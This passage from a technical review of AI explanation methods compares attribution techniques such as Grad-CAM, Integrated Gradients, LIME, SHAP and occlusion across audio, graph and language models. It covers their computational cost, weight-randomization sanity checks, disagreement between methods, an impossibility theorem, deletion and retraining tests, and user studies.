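Many audio models take a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other, so image attribution methods can be applied to them. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) tested four methods in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, using a network that detects faulty machines by their sound. They removed one of five frequency bands at a time and checked whether removing bands with higher attributions changed the output more. The average rank correlation between attribution and output change was 0.530 for Integrated Gradients and 0.536 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's correlation varied much more between machines, from −0.253 for a toy train to 0.922 for a toy car.

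Occlusion, which covers small patches of the spectrogram and records the change in the output, reached 0.884. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion because both remove parts of the input. Removing a band is still the direct way to find out what happens when it is missing.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) tests surrogates, which can explain models without gradients. The researchers cut recordings into 100-millisecond segments, hid random stretches, and fitted surrogates to 3,000 altered copies of each recording. They then checked whether the important segments fell within the sound the model was meant to detect. For the spoken word "little", all the surrogates were almost perfect. On every other dataset, a random forest did better than the weighted sums of LIME and Kernel SHAP, probably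 because segments interact, although the forest's importance values have no sign.

Hiding a segment with noise worked better for drum recordings, while silence worked better for recordings of speech, music and dogs. Both are worth trying when explaining an audio model.

### Graphs

GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient run on networks that pass messages along edges. Input times gradient is the best starting point for ranking edges, given its lead in the 2026 benchmark. GNNExplainer is more useful for finding a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. LIME and Kernel SHAP can treat each edge as a feature to switch off, which helps when the network can only be queried through an interface. Knowledge graph embedding models don't pass messages, so they need a method such as Kelpie, which searches for influential training facts.

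### Access and cost

Customers of a hosted model can usually send inputs and read outputs, but not compute gradients. This rules out Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, Grad-ELLM and the algorithm of Liaw and colleagues. LIME, Kernel SHAP and ProxySPEX still work if the interface returns a suitable score.

For a chatbot, the probability needed is that of a response the user supplies. Probabilities for newly generated text aren't enough, because an altered prompt may lead to a different response. Without that probability, the user has to compare texts, as MExGen does. This takes more computation, because the model must write a new response to every altered prompt, one token at a time, while scoring a fixed response takes a single run.

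| Method | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and a backward pass through the upper layers |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| LIME | 5,000 runs by default for text and tables, 1,000 for images |
| Kernel SHAP | Often thousands of runs, multiplied by the number of background rows |
| GNNExplainer | A short training run, 100 steps by default in PyTorch Geometric |
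| ContextCite | 64 runs |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features, in the published tests |

If one run takes two seconds, ContextCite needs about two minutes and LIME, at its default setting, nearly three hours. Running many altered inputs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. GNNExplainer's training steps can't run in parallel because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

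### First choices

These recommendations balance the evidence so far against the model access and computation each method requires. The evidence is strongest for tree-based models and weakest for language models, where few studies compare the newest methods with each other.

| Data and model | First choice | Second choice | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, decision trees | Tree SHAP | Kernel SHAP | How it fills in absent columns |
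| Table, neural network | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP | Baseline |
| Table, no gradients | Kernel SHAP | LIME with nearby real rows | Background data |
| Image, large objects | Grad-CAM or HiResCAM | Integrated Gradients, summed by region | Layer |
| Image, fine detail | Integrated Gradients | Guided Integrated Gradients | Baseline |
| Image, no gradients | LIME | Kernel SHAP | How it cuts up the image |
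| Text, small classifier | ProxySPEX | Integrated Gradients | What replaces a hidden word |
| Language model with probabilities | C-LIME or ContextCite on sentences | ProxySPEX | Which response to score |
| Language model, text only | C-LIME with BERTScore | Leave-one-out on sentences | Similarity measure |
| Time series, with attention | Gradient-weighted attention | Integrated Gradients | Which layers have attention |
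| Time series, without attention | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP | Meaning of a zero baseline |
| Audio | Occlusion | Random-forest surrogate | Silence or noise |
| Graph, message passing | Input times gradient | GNNExplainer, several runs | How the test removes edges |
| Knowledge graph, embeddings | Kelpie | Retraining without suspected facts | Size of the drop in rank that counts |

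## Tests that compare the methods' reliability

A method can suit the data and still return maps that depend little on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that some attribution maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph and uses no model. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to tell whether it depends on the network.

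### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues overwrote a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the attribution map at each stage with the original. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. They used Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

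A second test shuffled the labels of the training images instead. A network trained on these images until it had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as having passed both tests, because its maps changed in each. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between old and new attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if the attributions kept their signs, but it stayed high if absolute values were used. The outline of a bird also remained visible in the absolute-value pictures.

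Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure used. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed. Coarse, smooth maps may get a high SSIM regardless of what they highlight, but the result still makes Grad-CAM's pass less clear-cut.

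Two of the researchers behind Integrated Gradients had already objected to an earlier version of this work. In *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), they point out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns these pixels zero regardless of the network, and the shared zeros raise the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries is set to zero in both. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell to about 0.4. Multiplying one image by two unrelated lists of random numbers produces two results with nearly the same correlation, 0.42, because bright pixels tend to get large values in both.

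So the attributions do respond to the weights, but a picture that omits their signs hides this. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people who work with images look at the pictures, not the numbers, so the original criticism still applies for those people.

### Why a bigger change isn't better

A method that returned new random numbers every time would get a top score on the weight test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, unless two maps tend to be opposites, their expected SSIM is lowest when they are uncorrelated, as random maps are. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so their good results on this test may partly reflect noise.

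Scrambling the top layers also leaves some of the network's original behavior intact. If one unit in a lower layer responds ten times as strongly as another and random weights pass both signals on, the stronger unit still contributes more in about 94% of cases. Regions with strong responses therefore tend to stay important. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled part of a ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same after scrambling.

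The choice of task can also affect which methods fail. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the one expected for an untrained network. In one task, each image shows two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depends only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. This refutes the claim that the method ignores the model, but it doesn't make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where its maps may look the same for a good network and a useless one.

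Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test with two new versions. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second measures how much more disordered a map becomes after all the network's weights are randomized. With the second version, none of ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

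*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a vision transformer with a built-in explanation, shows that the result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. After full randomization, Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 to the original maps, where 1 means that two maps are proportional. The built-in map appears to fail the test by this measure because its similarity stayed at 0.963, but the overlap between its top 10% of patches before and after was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

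LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the model's outputs, so they can hardly fail this kind of test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied them to a ResNet-50 with fully random weights, whose output no longer depended on the superpixels. Both methods correctly gave every superpixel the same value.

### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Almost all thought the raw values of different methods weren't comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

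Krishna and colleagues based measures of agreement on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement counts a feature only if both methods put it in the same position. If one method's top three are income, debt and age, and another's are income, age and job, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, input times gradient and SmoothGrad, but not Grad-CAM. One model they used was a small neural network that predicts from seven features whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used on criminal defendants, would rate someone as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because the researchers increased the number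 of samples until the attributions settled.

Their results for text and images varied widely:

| Model | Methods | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic classifier | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 words | Below 0.1 |
| News topic classifier | Gradient and input times gradient | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation of image regions | 0.90 |
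| ResNet-18, photographs | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of pixels | 0.001 |

The high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is probably due in part to the features they scored, which were regions that people had outlined in the photographs. A photograph has far fewer such regions than pixels.

Much of the disagreement on tabular data arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, but the two pairs disagreed. The first pair measures the effect of a small change in a feature, and the second measures the feature's contribution. These measures gave opposite rankings in the investment example from the introduction. A disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong, but the user has to decide which quantity to measure.

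Few practitioners seem to resolve disagreements this way. In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose which explanation to rely on, they picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and input times gradient in only 7.0%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

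Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults. The implausible word "Posting" exposed the bad newsgroup classifier, and someone who preferred the more sensible explanation would have missed it. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

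*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model in a way that controls how much attribution methods disagree about it. This may reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. The approach also can't help with a model that is already in use.

### What a complete attribution can't settle

Measuring faithfulness won't help if the attributions don't contain the answer to the question being asked. The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned in the introduction, concerns questions about how the score changes when one feature moves within some range around its current value, such as whether the score rises with income, falls with it, or doesn't depend on it.

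Suppose a model has one feature, x, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. In model A, the score starts at 0, falls to −0.2 at x = 0.8 and then climbs steadily to 0.2 at x = 1.2. Model B's score is the negative of model A's, so it falls between 0.8 and 1.2. Both models score 0 at the baseline and at the input. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between those two scores, so x gets an attribution of 0 in both models, as it would in a model that ignores x. A rule that predicts a rising score at the input with probability p when the attribution is 0 is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B, so its average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

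The theorem extends this to many features and to any pair of behaviours within the range. It needs four conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline, or at least some of the background data, lies outside the range in question.
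- The model could be any of a rich class, which includes functions that behave as required inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks are rich enough.

Under these conditions, a user can keep any chosen behaviour of the function near the input and still give the attribution any desired value by changing the function further away. If a test uses the attribution to tell two behaviours apart, its worst-case probabilities of correctly identifying each one add up to at most 1.

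Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases, since real networks aren't worst cases. They considered models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with suitable background data, a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is weak evidence about heatmaps, because the test changed one pixel at a time and few users want to know the effect of a single pixel.

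Users can still answer several questions about a model. If the model is known to be linear, the attributions show how it behaves. For a sufficiently small change to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because they depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether ten watermark pixels affect a score, finding over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the score can't change faster than the pixels do.

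The theorem also doesn't address how to divide the difference between the score and a reference score, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients are designed to do. It doesn't cover LIME, Grad-CAM or GNNExplainer, but that isn't evidence that they do better.

### Removing the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the model's score after each step. The score should fall quickly if the attributions are faithful. Suppose the score starts at 0.9, and removing features by one method's ranking lowers it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, while another's lowers it to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The first method does better because its average over the four points is lower, at 0.45 compared with 0.575. Sarpong and Commey explain that an insertion test starts from an input such as a blurred image and adds the top features first, so a fast rise is good.

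Removing pixels produces images unlike those the network trained on. If a black square lowers the score for "dog", the network may have needed the hidden pixels, or the square itself may have caused the drop. Binder and colleagues filled the removed areas with patches from a blurred copy of the image, which keep the colours but lose the texture. They acknowledge that the resulting images are still partly implausible and that other fillings would give different measurements. The life-expectancy and digit experiments described earlier had the same problem, since the best method changed with the filling.

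Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 regions that had the highest attributions in each. Guided backpropagation clearly beat Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and input times gradient, although it does worst when the network's weights are scrambled. They consider the deletion test more important because it is run on the trained network, while nobody would use a scrambled one. That is a good reason to compare methods by deletion, but a method that does well on this test can still produce pictures that don't reveal that a network is broken.

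Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Krishna and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues, deals with the unfamiliar images by including them in training. Researchers remove the top-ranked features from the data and train the model again on the altered images. If the new model's accuracy drops a lot, the removed features carried information that the remaining ones couldn't replace.

But after retraining, the test concerns a different model. Suppose two columns are identical and the original model reads only the first. A faithful method gives all the credit to the first column. When that column is removed, the retrained model can read the second instead, so accuracy doesn't drop and the faithful method scores poorly. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If it has the outline of a dog, a retrained network may learn to recognize the outline. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review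 of evaluation measures, mentions retraining together with weight randomization as tests that change the model. Retraining also requires the training data and a lot of computation, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

No method was best in all recent benchmarks either. Integrated Gradients did well on hospital records, but occlusion did far better than it on machine sounds. *qZACH-ViT* reports strong results on perturbation tests for RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image. However, after the network was randomized, RISE's maps still had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 to the originals. The patch rankings did change, so this isn't a clear failure, but the paper treats the strong perturbation results with caution.

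### Do attributions help people?

A faithful attribution isn't much use if people can't act on it. LIME helped people find the faults in the wolf and newsgroup classifiers, but those faults were visible in the explanations.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes an experiment by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues with a harder task. Participants edited hotel reviews to make BERT, a language model, less confident in its classification while keeping the reviewer's opinion recognizable to a human reader. This required them to anticipate how the model would respond to new wording. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't help them, but participants who used a linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions were significantly better at changing the classification.

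One plausible reason is that a local explanation covers only the words already in the review. Someone replacing "dirty" needs to know the effect of words that aren't there yet, which a global list of word weights can show. The result is evidence against using local explanations to predict how a model will respond to new inputs, but not against using them to spot a suspicious word.

Explanations can also do harm by making people trust a model too much. Galinkin cites studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random, and concludes that adopting LIME, SHAP or SmoothGrad may be worse than using no explanation. The risk is greatest when people only accept or reject predictions, as doctors might. An engineer looking for faults can test a suspicion directly, for example by adding snow to a photograph of a husky. Developers can also build models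 that mislead LIME and SHAP, so a reassuring explanation is weak evidence if the person providing it has a reason to hide the model's faults.

Given these findings, a study that tests attributions on people should include many wrong predictions and a group that sees random attributions. Otherwise, it could reward mere trust in the model, as the drug-repurposing pilot may have done.
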